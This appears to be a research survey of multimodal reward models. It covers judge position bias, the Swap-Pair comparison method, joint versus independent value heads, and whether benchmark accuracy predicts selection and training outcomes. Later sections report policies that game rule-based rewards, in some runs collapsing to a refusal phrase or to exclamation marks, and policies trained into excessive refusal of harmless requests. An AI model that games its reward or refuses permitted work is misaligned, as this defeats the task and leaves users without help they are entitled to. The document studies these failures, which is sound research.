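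The evidence covers open-weight judges, whose probabilities researchers can read directly. Chang and colleagues also showed Claude Opus 5.5 the added images that had the most effect on Qwen3-VL-8B. These images changed Claude's choice of winner in 15.8% of sets, while repeating the same question several times changed it in 18.3%. Images chosen to mislead Qwen evidently don't mislead Claude, though the variation in Claude's answers would hide a small effect. A search for images that mislead Claude might still find some.

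### Why averaging over orders doesn't remove the effect

Averaging over several orders, the usual remedy for position bias, reduces the effect of order. When Qwen3-VL-8B judged each group of eight images in a single message, reordering the images changed the winner in 62.5% of groups. Averaging over eight orders lowered this to 25.0%.

Averaging over four orders does little about the effect of added images. It reduced the difference between worse images and copies from 31.1 points to 26.3 for Qwen3-VL-8B, but raised it from 22.4 to 24.7 for Qwen3-VL-32B. Averaging cancels the advantage of a particular position, but the added image is present in every order, so its influence remains.

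Two other remedies also failed. Correcting for the judge's preference for particular labels, such as "Image 3", left the difference at 30.8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B. Blocking attention between images, so that the model processed each one separately, slightly increased the difference. The model can still use every image when it processes the final question, so the influence probably enters when it forms its answer.

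Replacing the other images with noise stopped the switches between A, B and C, but then the bad image often won. Discarding images with low individual ratings before the comparison removed most of the effect, but this failed when a worse image's rating was close enough to the others to pass the filter.

### Swap-Pair

Chang and colleagues propose Swap-Pair, a method that never shows the judge more than two images at once. The judge can compare images directly, but a third image can't affect the comparison.

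The judge compares each pair in both orders. Suppose it gives image X an 80% chance of being better when X comes first and a 40% chance when X comes second. The method converts each chance to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that X is better to the chance that it isn't, which gives 1.39 and −0.41. Their sum, 0.98, is X's margin over its rival, and because it is positive, X wins the pair.

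Adding the log-odds from the two orders cancels a constant preference for the first image. If the judge's true preference for X is t and it adds b for whichever image comes first, the log-odds for X are t + b when X comes first and t − b when X comes second, which sum to 2t. An older method, pairwise ranking prompting, counts one vote per order, so it calls a pair a tie when the judge chooses the first image both times. With Qwen3-VL-8B, this happened for 45% of the pairs among A, B and C.

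The margins can still form a cycle, which lets a weak newcomer change the winner. Chang and colleagues give an example with these results:

| Pair | Winner | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 0.5 |
| B and C | B | 3 |
| C and A | C | 3 |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so each image has one win and the direct results can't break the tie. Adding up each image's margins, with losses counted as negative, gives −2.5 for A, 2.5 for B and 0 for C, so B wins. A fourth image, D, then loses to A and B but beats C. A and B now have two wins each, and A beat B, so a rule that counts wins and settles ties by the direct result picks A. Adding D changes the winner from B to A, even though D lost to both.

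Swap-Pair prevents this with the cover rule, which comes from the theory of tournaments. One image covers another if it beats both that image and everything that image beats. B covers D because B beats D and also C, the only image that D beats. The rule removes D before counting anything, and B wins as before.

Chang and colleagues prove that adding a covered image never changes the winner if the other margins stay the same. They do here, because each message contains only two images. If D beats the current winner and no image covers D, the winner can change, which is appropriate.

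In the test with 50 worse images, Swap-Pair reduced the difference from the control to between 0 and 1.4 points on all five judges.

### Choosing the best of eight

Consistency is useful only if the choices are good. Chang and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B choose from eight images for each of 256 prompts. They scored the choices with HPSv2.1, a model trained on human preferences, on a scale where 0% is the average result of choosing at random and 100% is always choosing the highest-scoring image. They repeated the test on GenAI-Rank, a benchmark with nine images per prompt, using human ratings instead of HPSv2.1.

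| Method | Messages for eight images | Winner changes when reordered (%) | Gain on HPSv2.1 (%) | Gain in human ratings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating each image alone | 8 | 0 | 43.1 | 31.0 |
| All images in one message | 1 | 62.5 | 47.5 | 27.6 |
| All images, averaged over eight orders | 8 | 25.0 | 58.0 | 33.8 |
| Pairs in one order | 28 | 48.4 | 47.7 | 30.7 |
| Pairs in both orders, counting votes | 56 | 15.6 | 56.1 | 35.1 |
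| Swap-Pair | 56 | 0 | 64.2 | 38.0 |

Rating each image alone gives it the same score regardless of the other images, but this method did worst on HPSv2.1, so consistency isn't enough. Direct comparison helped most when two images had similar ratings. In a separate test on HPDv2, when the individual ratings differed by less than half a point, Swap-Pair's accuracy in ordering pairs was 4.8 percentage points higher than the ratings' accuracy. When they differed by two points or more, the two methods were about equally accurate.

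That supports letting a response's result depend on one rival at a time. It doesn't quite count against value heads, because the ratings came from a general model without reward training. With the larger Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge, Swap-Pair also made better choices on GenAI-Rank than four published models that score images, but those models differ from the judge in more than the comparison method.

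The cover rule contributed little to these results. Choosing the image with the most wins achieved 62.7% on HPSv2.1, compared with 64.2% for the full method, and only 4.3% of the groups contained a cycle. Most of the benefit came from comparing pairs in both orders and keeping the strength of each preference.

Averaging one message over eight orders is a reasonable alternative to Swap-Pair that uses a seventh of the messages. It scored 6.2 points lower (95% interval 0.4 to 12.0).

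HPSv2.1 scores each image alone, and the GenAI-Rank figures come from human ratings of individual images. If people's preferences among images depended on the rest of the set, predicting that dependence would not raise a method's score on either measure.

### Training an image generator

Chang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator, using GRPO with eight images per prompt. Each image's reward was its share of wins against the other seven. Training did not use the cover rule. An image that loses all its comparisons gives every other image one extra win, so replacing it with another image that also loses them all doesn't change the others' advantages.

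The table shows how often HPSv2.1 scored the trained model's image higher than the original model's. The last column shows how often people preferred images from the Swap-Pair-trained model to images from the model in that row, counting each tie as half a win.

| Reward | HPSv2.1 win rate, 200 steps (%) | HPSv2.1 win rate, 600 steps (%) | People preferring Swap-Pair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating each image alone | 56.2 | not run | not run |
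| All images in one message | 55.0 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| All images, averaged over eight orders | 62.1 | 67.2 | 55.9 |
| Pairs in one order | 62.6 | 68.1 | 54.6 |
| Pairs in both orders, counting votes | 63.2 | 69.9 | 53.1 |
| Swap-Pair | 66.4 | 74.3 | – |

Swap-Pair has a large and clear advantage over putting all the images in one message, but its advantage over counting votes is less certain. The gap of 3.2 points at 200 steps has a 95% interval from −0.5 to 6.9, which includes zero, and the human preference of 53.1% is within the margin of error of an even split.

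Position bias can affect training when the judge sees each pair in only one order. The judge tended to prefer the first image in a pair, and the program always put the lower-numbered image first. The first image in each group therefore received an average reward of 0.625 and the eighth only 0.376, although the numbering had nothing to do with quality. With Swap-Pair, the average was 0.50 at every position.

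People also preferred the Swap-Pair-trained model to models trained with either of two independent scorers, PickScore (56.5% to 43.5%) and HPSv2.1 (58.1% to 41.9%). The judge is a much larger model than either scorer, so these results don't isolate the effect of comparing images.

Jia and colleagues found some benefit from judging a whole group at once when training a model to answer visual questions. Their judge either rated each reasoned answer alone or ranked all the correct ones together. After training, the model gave a correct answer with reasoning that supported it on 54.7% of questions with group ranking and 52.3% with separate ratings, a gap of about 60 questions out of 2,500. Chang and colleagues found no such advantage over separate ratings when they put all the candidates in one message. The benefit may therefore not carry over from ranking written reasoning to ranking images,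 though neither study tested both tasks.

### What 56 messages cost

Judging a group of eight images took 4.93 seconds with Swap-Pair and 0.22 seconds with a single message containing all eight. The relative difference is smaller in training, where a step took 81.2 seconds with Swap-Pair and 43.6 with the single message, because generating the images and updating the generator take most of the time.

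In this experiment, Swap-Pair reached a win rate of 66.4% in 4.5 GPU-hours, while training for 600 steps with the single message reached 58.6% in 7.3 GPU-hours.

Choosing the best of eight images doesn't require every comparison. A system can start with a likely winner and compare it with the other seven in both orders, which takes 14 messages. If it beats all seven, it must be the overall winner. If it loses to any of them, the system tries an image that beat it, and makes the remaining comparisons only if no image beats all the others. This gives the same choices as making every comparison, with 24.3 messages on average. Training still needs all 56 messages, because every image needs its own share of wins.

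### Joint and independent value heads

Chang and colleagues studied generative judges. Yang and colleagues ran the most direct test for discriminative models, training a joint scorer and an independent scorer on each of two backbones. They report using the same 73,000 examples for both. The table shows accuracy in April 2026.

| Benchmark | Molmo2-4B, joint (%) | Molmo2-4B, independent (%) | Qwen3-VL-4B, joint (%) | Qwen3-VL-4B, independent (%) |
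|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 62.1 | 57.7 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 73.8 | 61.9 | 71.2 | 73.5 |
| MM-RLHF RewardBench | 88.8 | 64.7 | 84.7 | 88.8 |
| VideoRewardBench | 64.3 | 60.8 | 64.9 | 58.1 |
| MR2Bench-Image (best of 4) | 52.5 | 41.2 | 58.8 | 49.6 |
| MR2Bench-Video (best of 4) | 47.1 | 37.6 | 47.5 | 40.6 |
| Average | 64.8 | 54.0 | 65.1 | 63.0 |

With Molmo2-4B, joint scoring beats independent scoring on every benchmark, but the independent scorer looks like a weak baseline. It got 64.7% on MM-RLHF RewardBench, where the same backbone got 73.5% as a judge with no reward training and the independent scorer built on Qwen3-VL-4B got 88.8%. Something probably went wrong in training the Molmo2-4B scorer. Without that benchmark, joint scoring's average lead shrinks from 10.8 points to 8.1.

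The Qwen3-VL-4B results are more balanced. Independent scoring does better on all three pairwise image benchmarks, by 2.3 to 4.1 points. Joint scoring does better on both benchmarks with four responses, by 9.2 points on images and 6.9 on video, and on the pairwise video benchmark, by 6.8. Joint scoring may therefore help most when there are several candidates, but its lead on the pairwise video benchmark shows that the number of candidates doesn't fully explain the results.

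The joint Qwen model's scores also match those in the paper's main results on five of the six benchmarks and differ by 0.3 points on the sixth, so the two tables may describe the same model. If that model was trained on more than the 73,000 examples, the comparison is unfair to the independent scorer.

A larger problem is that the input format and the loss changed together. The joint scorers were trained with cross-entropy and the independent scorers with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the two losses differ when an example has more than two responses. Cross-entropy could explain part of the joint scorers' advantage on the four-response benchmarks, because it trains the model directly on the task they test.

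It would be easy to separate the effect of the loss from the effect of seeing the rival responses. A developer could score each response in its own pass and then apply cross-entropy, since the loss is computed from the scores alone. If this independent scorer matched the joint one on sets of four, the advantage would come from the loss. If it did worse, that would be much better evidence that seeing the rivals helps. Yang and colleagues don't report this experiment.

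Li and colleagues' results are another reason for caution. Their Candidate Attention model had access to every candidate but usually did no better than a pointwise model with a scoring head of nearly the same size. Good accuracy doesn't prove that a joint scorer compares responses, even though its architecture allows it to.

### Six comparisons or one choice

Yang and colleagues had 13 generative judges pick the best of four answers both from six pairwise comparisons and by direct choice. The table shows how switching to direct choice changed accuracy for some of these judges, as of April 2026.

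| Model | MR2Bench-Image (points) | MR2Bench-Video (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −2.1 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +6.7 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −2.9 | −0.2 |
| InternVL3-78B | −12.9 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-Critic | +0.4 | +3.0 |
| R1-Reward | −18.8 | −8.9 |

R1-Reward, which was trained only on pairs, lost the most accuracy on both benchmarks. For the other 12 models, direct choice was 1.3 points worse on average for images and 0.2 points better for video. Qwen3-VL-32B gained 6.7 points on images, but that is a difference of only 16 out of 240 questions, and it gained just one point on the larger video benchmark.

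This is consistent with Chang and colleagues' finding that Swap-Pair chose much better images than a single message containing all of them, because Yang and colleagues compared each pair in only one order and counted wins. When Chang and colleagues used that method, it did about as well as a single message, achieving 47.7% of the possible gain compared with 47.5%. Splitting a choice into pairs seems to help only when the judge compares each pair in both orders. Otherwise, position bias can cancel the benefit of leaving out the other candidates.

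The comparison also shows that good accuracy doesn't guarantee consistent choices. Qwen3-VL-32B gained more than any other model from having all four answers in one message, but it was also one of the five judges that changed their winner when Chang and colleagues added worse images.

### The missing test for joint scorers

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues test whether adding a worse response changes which response a discriminative joint scorer ranks first. The results for generative judges make such a change plausible, but a value head trained on shuffled sets of responses might learn to ignore irrelevant rivals.

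Because of the causal mask, adding a worse answer D at the end can't switch the winner from A to B, but adding it at the start could.

A suitable test would put 50 different bad answers in the first position, one at a time, and compare the results with those from 50 trivial edits of one bad answer. It should use sets in which the top answers are close, because the generative judges switched most often on those sets. Repeating the test with the order reversed would separate the effect of the bad answer's content from the effect of its position.

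If joint scorers turned out to be sensitive to rival answers, putting new answers last would protect the existing scores in best-of-N selection. It wouldn't solve the problem in GRPO, where the policy generates a new group of answers for every prompt and one of them has to come first.

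## Do benchmark scores predict results in selection and training?

A benchmark helps a developer choose a reward model only if higher-scoring models produce better selections or better policies after training. Few studies of multimodal models have checked this, and their results conflict.

### A strong correlation on exam questions

The best evidence that benchmark scores predict results comes from Li and colleagues, who built VL-RewardBench. They had two policies, Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, write eight answers to each question in MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images. Each of six generative judges then picked the best of the eight. A judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench correlated with how much its choices improved the policy's accuracy, at 0.946 for Qwen2-VL and 0.914 for LLaVA-OneVision. With GPT-4o as the judge, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%.

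The correlation of 0.914 comes from only six judges, so its usual 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.40 to 0.99. The second policy adds some support, but less than a new set of judges would.

The test conditions also make a high correlation more likely. The 16 judges that Li and colleagues ran on VL-RewardBench scored between 33.9% and 62.5%, averaged over its three categories. Judges that far apart are easy to rank, but developers more often have to choose between models a few points apart.

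The two tests also overlap. A quarter of VL-RewardBench consists of exam and mathematics questions, some of them from MMMU-Pro. A judge that can solve such a question can pick the right answer whether it is given two candidates or eight. The result therefore supports using VL-RewardBench to choose a judge for exam questions, but provides little evidence about captions, open-ended answers or discriminative models.

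### A reward defined by its training pairs

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, published in October 2026, examined discriminative models and reached a much less encouraging conclusion. Its reward model is a linear value head on a frozen Qwen3-VL backbone. The head learns to score a real caption above an altered copy, and has only 2,048 parameters when used with the two-billion-parameter backbone.

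Half of the altered captions differ from the original by a single word, such as a colour or a number. The rest change every such word, attach the end of another caption, shuffle the sentences, or substitute a caption from a different image. A program generated 22,000 pairs of real and altered captions in ten seconds on one processor core. Training processes eight pairs at a time and compares every real caption with every altered one, for 64 comparisons.

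The head takes its input from a middle layer of the backbone, averaged over the response's tokens. The researchers chose the layer by its accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench, so this step did use human labels. The best layer was twelve layers below the top for the 8- and 32-billion-parameter backbones. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with a published 65.8% for GPT-4o.

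Because the backbone never changes, it's possible to work out what the head learns. Let d be the hidden state of the preferred caption minus that of the rejected one. With a fixed penalty on large weights, the head's weights w satisfy

w = (β / λ) × average of (probability of misordering the pair × d)

Here β scales the scores and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The weights are an average of the differences between preferred and rejected captions, and pairs that the head still tends to get wrong count most. (The optimiser used in the experiments, AdamW, doesn't apply exactly this penalty, so the formula is only a guide to the trained heads.)

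The training pairs therefore determine what the reward measures. If the rejected captions have wrong colours, the head learns whatever distinguishes right colours from wrong ones. If they describe other images, it learns to detect whether a caption fits the image's topic, which doesn't help it choose between two captions about the same kayaker.

In one variant, the researchers trained a head to prefer captions written by people to captions written by the policy for the same images. It scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, and the captions it chose mentioned more false objects than randomly chosen ones did. It had apparently learned to recognise human writing, which does not help when models wrote all the candidates.

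### Two heads with the same score

In the paper's central experiment, the researchers trained two heads on different parts of the same data. They used CLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits a picture, to measure how much the alteration in each pair lowered the match between caption and image. One head was trained on the quarter of pairs with the largest drops and the other on the quarter with the smallest. Each head used 15,000 pairs and the two-billion-parameter backbone.

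On five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, the two heads scored 59.7% and 60.3%, effectively a tie. On VL-RewardBench, the first head scored 72.0% on hallucination and 63.4% on reasoning, while the second scored 78.4% and 56.8%. Someone choosing by the Multimodal RewardBench scores would have had no reason to prefer either head, although the second was 6.4 points better at judging hallucination.

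The 6.4-point gap on the 749 hallucination pairs is nearly three standard errors, so it is probably real. The 6.6-point gap on reasoning comes from 317 pairs and could be chance. Each head had only one training run.

The two sets of pairs also differ in where the caption was altered, which has little to do with how visible the error is. CLIP reads at most 77 tokens, and the captions average 150 words. In 43% of all pairs, the alteration comes after CLIP's cutoff, so the measured drop is exactly zero. The small-drop group consists of these pairs. One head may therefore have learned mostly from errors near the start of a caption and the other from errors near the end.

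The experiment still shows that two reward models can tie on one benchmark despite having learned different things. But another benchmark revealed the difference, so the experiment doesn't show that benchmarks in general miss such differences.

### Choosing among 16 responses

The researchers next tested whether benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-16 results. They sampled responses from Qwen3-VL policies with two billion and eight billion parameters. The tasks included captions, exam questions, mathematics, and 500 hard questions that Claude wrote about photographs.

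The table gives the accuracy of the chosen answers to the hard questions. The untrained judge picks the answer that the two-billion-parameter model gives the highest probability.

| Selection method | Answers from the 2B policy (%) | Answers from the 8B policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 67.2 | 64.8 |
| Majority vote | 73.6 | 66.8 |
| Untrained judge | 71.4 | 76.0 |
| 2B value head | 74.2 | 77.6 |
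| 8B value head | 76.2 | 74.0 |
| Best possible choice | 94.0 | 88.4 |

Which of the two heads scores higher depends on the policy. The larger head, which is also more accurate on VL-RewardBench, leads by 2 points with the smaller policy and trails by 3.6 points with the larger one. These gaps amount to 10 and 18 questions, so the reversal is uncertain. But the expected advantage for the more accurate head appears with only one of the two policies.

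Benchmark accuracy also overstated what training had added. The untrained judge scored 56.9% on VL-RewardBench, about ten points below the 2B head. In choosing among the larger policy's answers, it was only 1.6 points behind, which is within the margin of error.

The distribution of correct answers among the candidates mattered more. The larger policy often repeated the same wrong answer. Its most common answer made up 85% of the samples on average and was wrong on about a third of the questions. Majority vote was therefore nearly useless, and every judge beat it by at least 7 points. On standard mathematics and exam questions, where agreement was a good sign of correctness, majority vote beat the value head by 1.4 to 3.8 points. A pairwise benchmark doesn't measure how often a policy's answers agree, or whether agreement is a sign that they're right.

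Such a vote is not possible with captions, so the measure was CHAIR, a program that compares the objects named in a caption with the labelled objects in the photograph. The next table shows the share of captions that mention at least one object that is not in the photograph, averaged over two sets of prompts and both policies.

| Choice of caption | Captions with an absent object (%) |
|---|---|
| One caption, always taking the most probable next token | 37.1 |
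| Random choice from 16 samples | 39.1 |
| 8B head trained on altered captions | 39.7 |
| 2B head retrained on checked outputs | 32.1 |
| Best possible choice from 16 | 7.7 |

The 8B head did no better than chance at selecting captions, even though for more than nine prompts in ten, at least one of the 16 captions named no absent objects.

### Learning from the policy's own mistakes

The retrained head in that table learned from different pairs, drawn from the policies' own outputs. The researchers checked these outputs automatically, using known answers for exam and mathematics questions and CHAIR for captions. They then paired a correct output with an incorrect one for the same prompt, which gave 3,462 pairs. This trained the head to choose between good and bad outputs of one policy, as best-of-N selection requires.

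This cut the share of captions that mention absent objects by 5.1 points compared with the most probable caption (95% interval 3.1 to 7.1). However, the training pairs came from the same pools of candidates as the test. The safer figure is 4.1 points (1.1 to 6.9), which the researchers got by leaving all pairs from one set of caption prompts out of training and testing on that set.

CHAIR also supplied the labels for the caption pairs, so a head trained on them should have an advantage when tested with CHAIR, even on new prompts. CHAIR doesn't penalise a wrong colour or an invented action, and a caption can score better by naming fewer objects. The experiment therefore shows that the head reduced mentions of absent objects, but not that the captions became more truthful overall or remained as informative.

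The retrained head's accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%. About 70% of its new pairs were exam and mathematics answers, so the training did little to preserve its accuracy in other categories. The abstract reports lower scores on every reward benchmark, but the detailed results include some gains, so selection can evidently improve without a loss of benchmark accuracy. On the reasoning task of Multimodal RewardBench 2, accuracy rose slightly, from 53.3% to 53.9%. A four-billion-parameter version, which started from the head trained on altered captions, also improved on VL-RewardBench, from 68.0% to 69.0%.

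The approach also helped with generated images. Qwen-Image produced twelve pictures for each of 160 difficult prompts, and an object detector checked the objects, counts, colours and positions. A head trained on 3,000 checked pairs picked a passing image 5.4 percentage points more often than random choice (95% interval 0.5 to 10.3). CLIP, without this training, beat random choice by 3.0 points. Again, the same detector labelled the training pairs and graded the result.

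### Better selection, then better training?

A reward model that selects well may not train a better policy. The same paper tested this with one round of DPO, a method that trains a policy directly on preference pairs. The untrained policy mentioned absent objects in 44.6% of its captions. Training lowered this rate to 39.0% with pairs picked by the 8B head, 41.4% with checked pairs, and 41.2% with randomly labelled pairs. The checked pairs, which had produced the best selector, gave no advantage over random labels on this measure.

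The head's pairs also made captions 7% shorter, which leaves less room for false objects. The share of object mentions that are false is less sensitive to length. The checked pairs lowered this share the most, from 8.3% to 7.3%, while random labels lowered it to 8.2%. The paper concludes that it hasn't shown that the selector affects training. In image generation, by contrast, Chang and colleagues' Swap-Pair did best both at choosing images and as a training reward.

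Yang and colleagues report a large difference in training between their joint scorer and an independent scorer. They used each as the reward in GRPO, starting from Molmo2-4B both times. Language models graded the results on three open-ended tests: WildVision, LLaVA-Bench and MMHal, which measures hallucination.

| Policy | WildVision win rate (%) | LLaVA-Bench score | MMHal score (0–6) |
|---|---|---|---|
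| Before GRPO | 54.6 | 92.4 | 3.98 |
| GRPO with the joint scorer | 60.2 | 97.0 | 4.25 |
| GRPO with the independent scorer | 55.8 | 91.6 | 4.17 |

The joint scorer raised the WildVision win rate by 5.6 points, and the independent scorer raised it by 1.2. The joint scorer also had higher benchmark accuracy, so at first sight the benchmarks predicted which scorer was the better reward.

But the independent result is the best of four runs, and none of them used the joint run's settings. In the next table, the KL penalty is how strongly training penalizes drift from the starting policy.

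| Reward | Weights trained | Learning rate | KL penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | All except the image encoder | 0.00001 | 0.05 | WildVision 60.2% |
| Independent | LoRA, rank 32 | 0.000005 | 0.02 | WildVision 55.8% |
| Independent | LoRA, rank 64 | 0.000005 | 0.02 | Only exclamation marks, for every input |
| Independent | Full fine-tuning | 0.000005 | 0.02 | Hallucination rate up from 39.6% to 52.1% |
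| Independent | Full fine-tuning | 0.000001 | 0.5 | WildVision 53.4% |

Two of the four independent runs exploited the reward, meaning that the policy raised its score while its answers got worse. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that independent rewards are unstable, but both failed runs also had a weaker KL penalty than the joint run (0.02 rather than 0.05). The only independent run with a penalty above 0.02 had ten times the joint run's penalty and a tenth of its learning rate. No independent run used the same settings as the joint run, a learning rate of 0.00001 and a penalty of 0.05.

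Their explanation is that a joint scorer gives a comparative reward while an independent one gives an absolute reward. GRPO weakens this argument, because it makes any reward comparative. They also point out that the joint scorer's reward on validation prompts rose steadily during training. This shows the policy learned to get higher scores from the joint scorer, but a policy that exploits its reward would do the same, so the gains on the three graded tests are better evidence.

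A simpler explanation is that the independent scorer was worse. Yang and colleagues' independent scorer averaged 54.0% across six benchmarks, compared with 64.8% for their joint scorer on the same backbone, and something may have gone wrong in training the independent one. If so, the GRPO result supports only the claim that a clearly inaccurate reward model trains a worse policy, and doesn't establish whether joint scoring is better for training.

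### Written and numerical rewards in training

In *Beyond Reward Scoring*, Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained policies with both families of reward model at three sizes of Qwen3-VL. All of them were trained on the same 39,369 preference pairs, about a quarter of which were about safety. The table gives each reward model's average accuracy on seven preference benchmarks and each policy's average score on eight tests of its answers, as of October 2026.

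| | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of discriminative reward model (%) | 69.8 | 79.8 | 77.7 |
| Accuracy of generative reward model (%) | 63.3 | 73.5 | 69.6 |
| Policy before training | 56.9 | 70.9 | 72.9 |
| Policy trained with PPO, discriminative reward | 59.2 | 72.0 | 74.7 |
| Policy trained with GRPO, discriminative reward | 61.3 | 70.5 | 71.3 |
| Policy trained with the generative reward | 56.2 | 71.6 | 74.1 |

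The discriminative reward model is 6 to 8 points more accurate than the generative one at every size, but training with it does not always produce a better policy. With PPO, its policies are better at every size, though by less than a point at the two larger ones. With GRPO, it produces the best policy in the table at two billion parameters but the worst trained policy at four and eight billion, where the policy ends up slightly worse than before training.

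The GRPO policies seem to have learned to refuse too often. SIUO tests requests that become risky only when the text and image are combined. For the four-billion-parameter model, GRPO raised the share of safe answers on SIUO from 43.7% to 70.7%, but the share of effective answers fell from 92.2% to 24.0%. A refusal is safe but seldom useful, and the safe response was always ranked first in the safety pairs used for training.

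Over-refusal also occurred with training methods other than GRPO and with rewards that weren't numerical. At two billion parameters, the policy trained with the generative reward had the lowest share of effective answers, 18.0%, down from 49.7% before training. Having the judge write out its verdict doesn't prevent over-refusal if the judge learned from the same imbalanced pairs.

Some of the averages depend on small tests. LLaVA-Bench has 60 questions here, and a 12.6-point drop on it lowers the eight-billion-parameter GRPO policy's average by about 1.6 points. A one-point difference between policies therefore means little, but the fall in effective answers is far too large to dismiss.

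Zou and colleagues propose PrefMind, which trains a policy and a separate critic together. The policy and critic discuss which of two responses people preferred. If both identify it correctly, the policy writes an improved answer and is rewarded when the critic prefers the new answer to the original preferred response. At four billion parameters, PrefMind's policy averaged 73.3, the best result at that size, although its critic's accuracy of 76.9% was below the discriminative model's 79.8%. Zou and colleagues attribute the gain to the policy's understanding of why people prefer one response. But a version without the discussion or the preferred answer as a starting point averaged 73.0, so those parts seem to have added very little at this size.

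### How policies exploit rewards

Studying exploitation requires a second measure of quality that doesn't feed into the reward. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a large model, Qwen3-VL-235B, to examine the trained policies' answers. It took no part in training in the main experiments. The policies had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The rewards were rules and automated checks instead of learned models of human preference, so the study is about what happens when a reward has known loopholes.

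They compared three rewards. The simplest scored the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. A better one also matched keywords against a reference answer. The most elaborate also checked for visual evidence, again by matching keywords. The table shows the share of answers that the large model classed as exploiting the reward, as of July 2026.

| Reward | 2B (%) | 4B (%) | 8B (%) | 32B (%) |
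|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the output | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Adding a match to the reference answer | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Adding keywords for visual evidence | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Larger policies exploited all three rewards less, but none stopped entirely. The visual check increased exploitation at every size, probably because a policy can name objects to collect the bonus without using the image. On questions about charts, a vision-language model checked the evidence instead, and exploitation fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that the reliability of the check matters more than the amount of information in the reward. The comparison supports that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because the task changed along with the check.

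They also tested three training algorithms with an absurd reward, which gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. Policies trained with GRPO exploited it in 48–53% of answers, and those trained with RLOO, a related method, did so in 67–68%. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the rate fell from 67.2% at two billion parameters to 45.5% at eight billion.

A short calculation suggests why GRPO was slower to collapse than RLOO. Suppose one of four answers contains the phrase and gets a reward of 5, while the other three get −1. In its standard form, RLOO subtracts the average of the other three rewards, so that answer's advantage is 5 − (−1) = 6. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which gives 1.73, the same as if the rewards were 1 and 0. The division limits the effect of an extreme reward. But two of Yang and colleagues' GRPO policies still collapsed, and a rate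 of about 50% is not safe.

### Why the findings differ

The policy is one source of disagreement. A reward model can order responses perfectly and still teach a particular policy very slowly. Suppose a policy gives answer A with probability p and answer B otherwise. If training raises A's logit, the average reward rises at the rate

p(1 − p) × (reward of A − reward of B)

With p = 0.5 and a reward gap of 1, the rate is 0.25. Shrinking the gap to 0.1 lowers it to 0.025, and raising p to 0.99 with the original gap lowers it to about 0.01. Pairwise accuracy is the same in all three cases because A always scores higher. The reward variance, which is the spread of rewards over the responses this policy gives, differs between them.

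The evidence that this matters in practice comes from text models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than a less accurate one whose rewards vary more across the policy's outputs. The same reward model can also suit one policy but not another. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the size of the gap between them but not the effect of a policy that nearly always gives the same answer.

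Selection results also depend on the candidates. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* added captions with one planted error to the pools of 16. Every scorer ranked the original above its faulty copy at least 93% of the time, but the heads trained on altered captions didn't select more truthful captions. The planted error lowered the score by only 0.3 to 1.1 standard deviations of the scores in the pool. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 is about 1.8 standard deviations above average, so other differences between captions can easily outweigh a false detail. Li and colleagues' exam questions are an easier test because a capable judge can work out which answers are right.

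Training can also amplify a reward model's errors far more than selection can. Best-of-N selection makes a response at most N times as likely as it was under the policy, because the response has to be among the N samples. If a policy writes a row of exclamation marks once in a million answers, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a million, however high its score. GRPO can raise that probability again at every step until the policy writes nothing else. Errors on very rare responses therefore do little harm in selection but can ruin training, and benchmarks made of ordinary answers don't test for them.

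Work on text models supports this caution. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen et al., 2025) found a weak positive relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it, and policies trained with equally accurate reward models could differ widely. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick et al., 2025) checked benchmark measures against training outcomes by training policies with different reward models and having people compare the policies' answers. This method requires a separate training run for every reward model, and the multimodal studies have so far compared only two or three reward models at a time.
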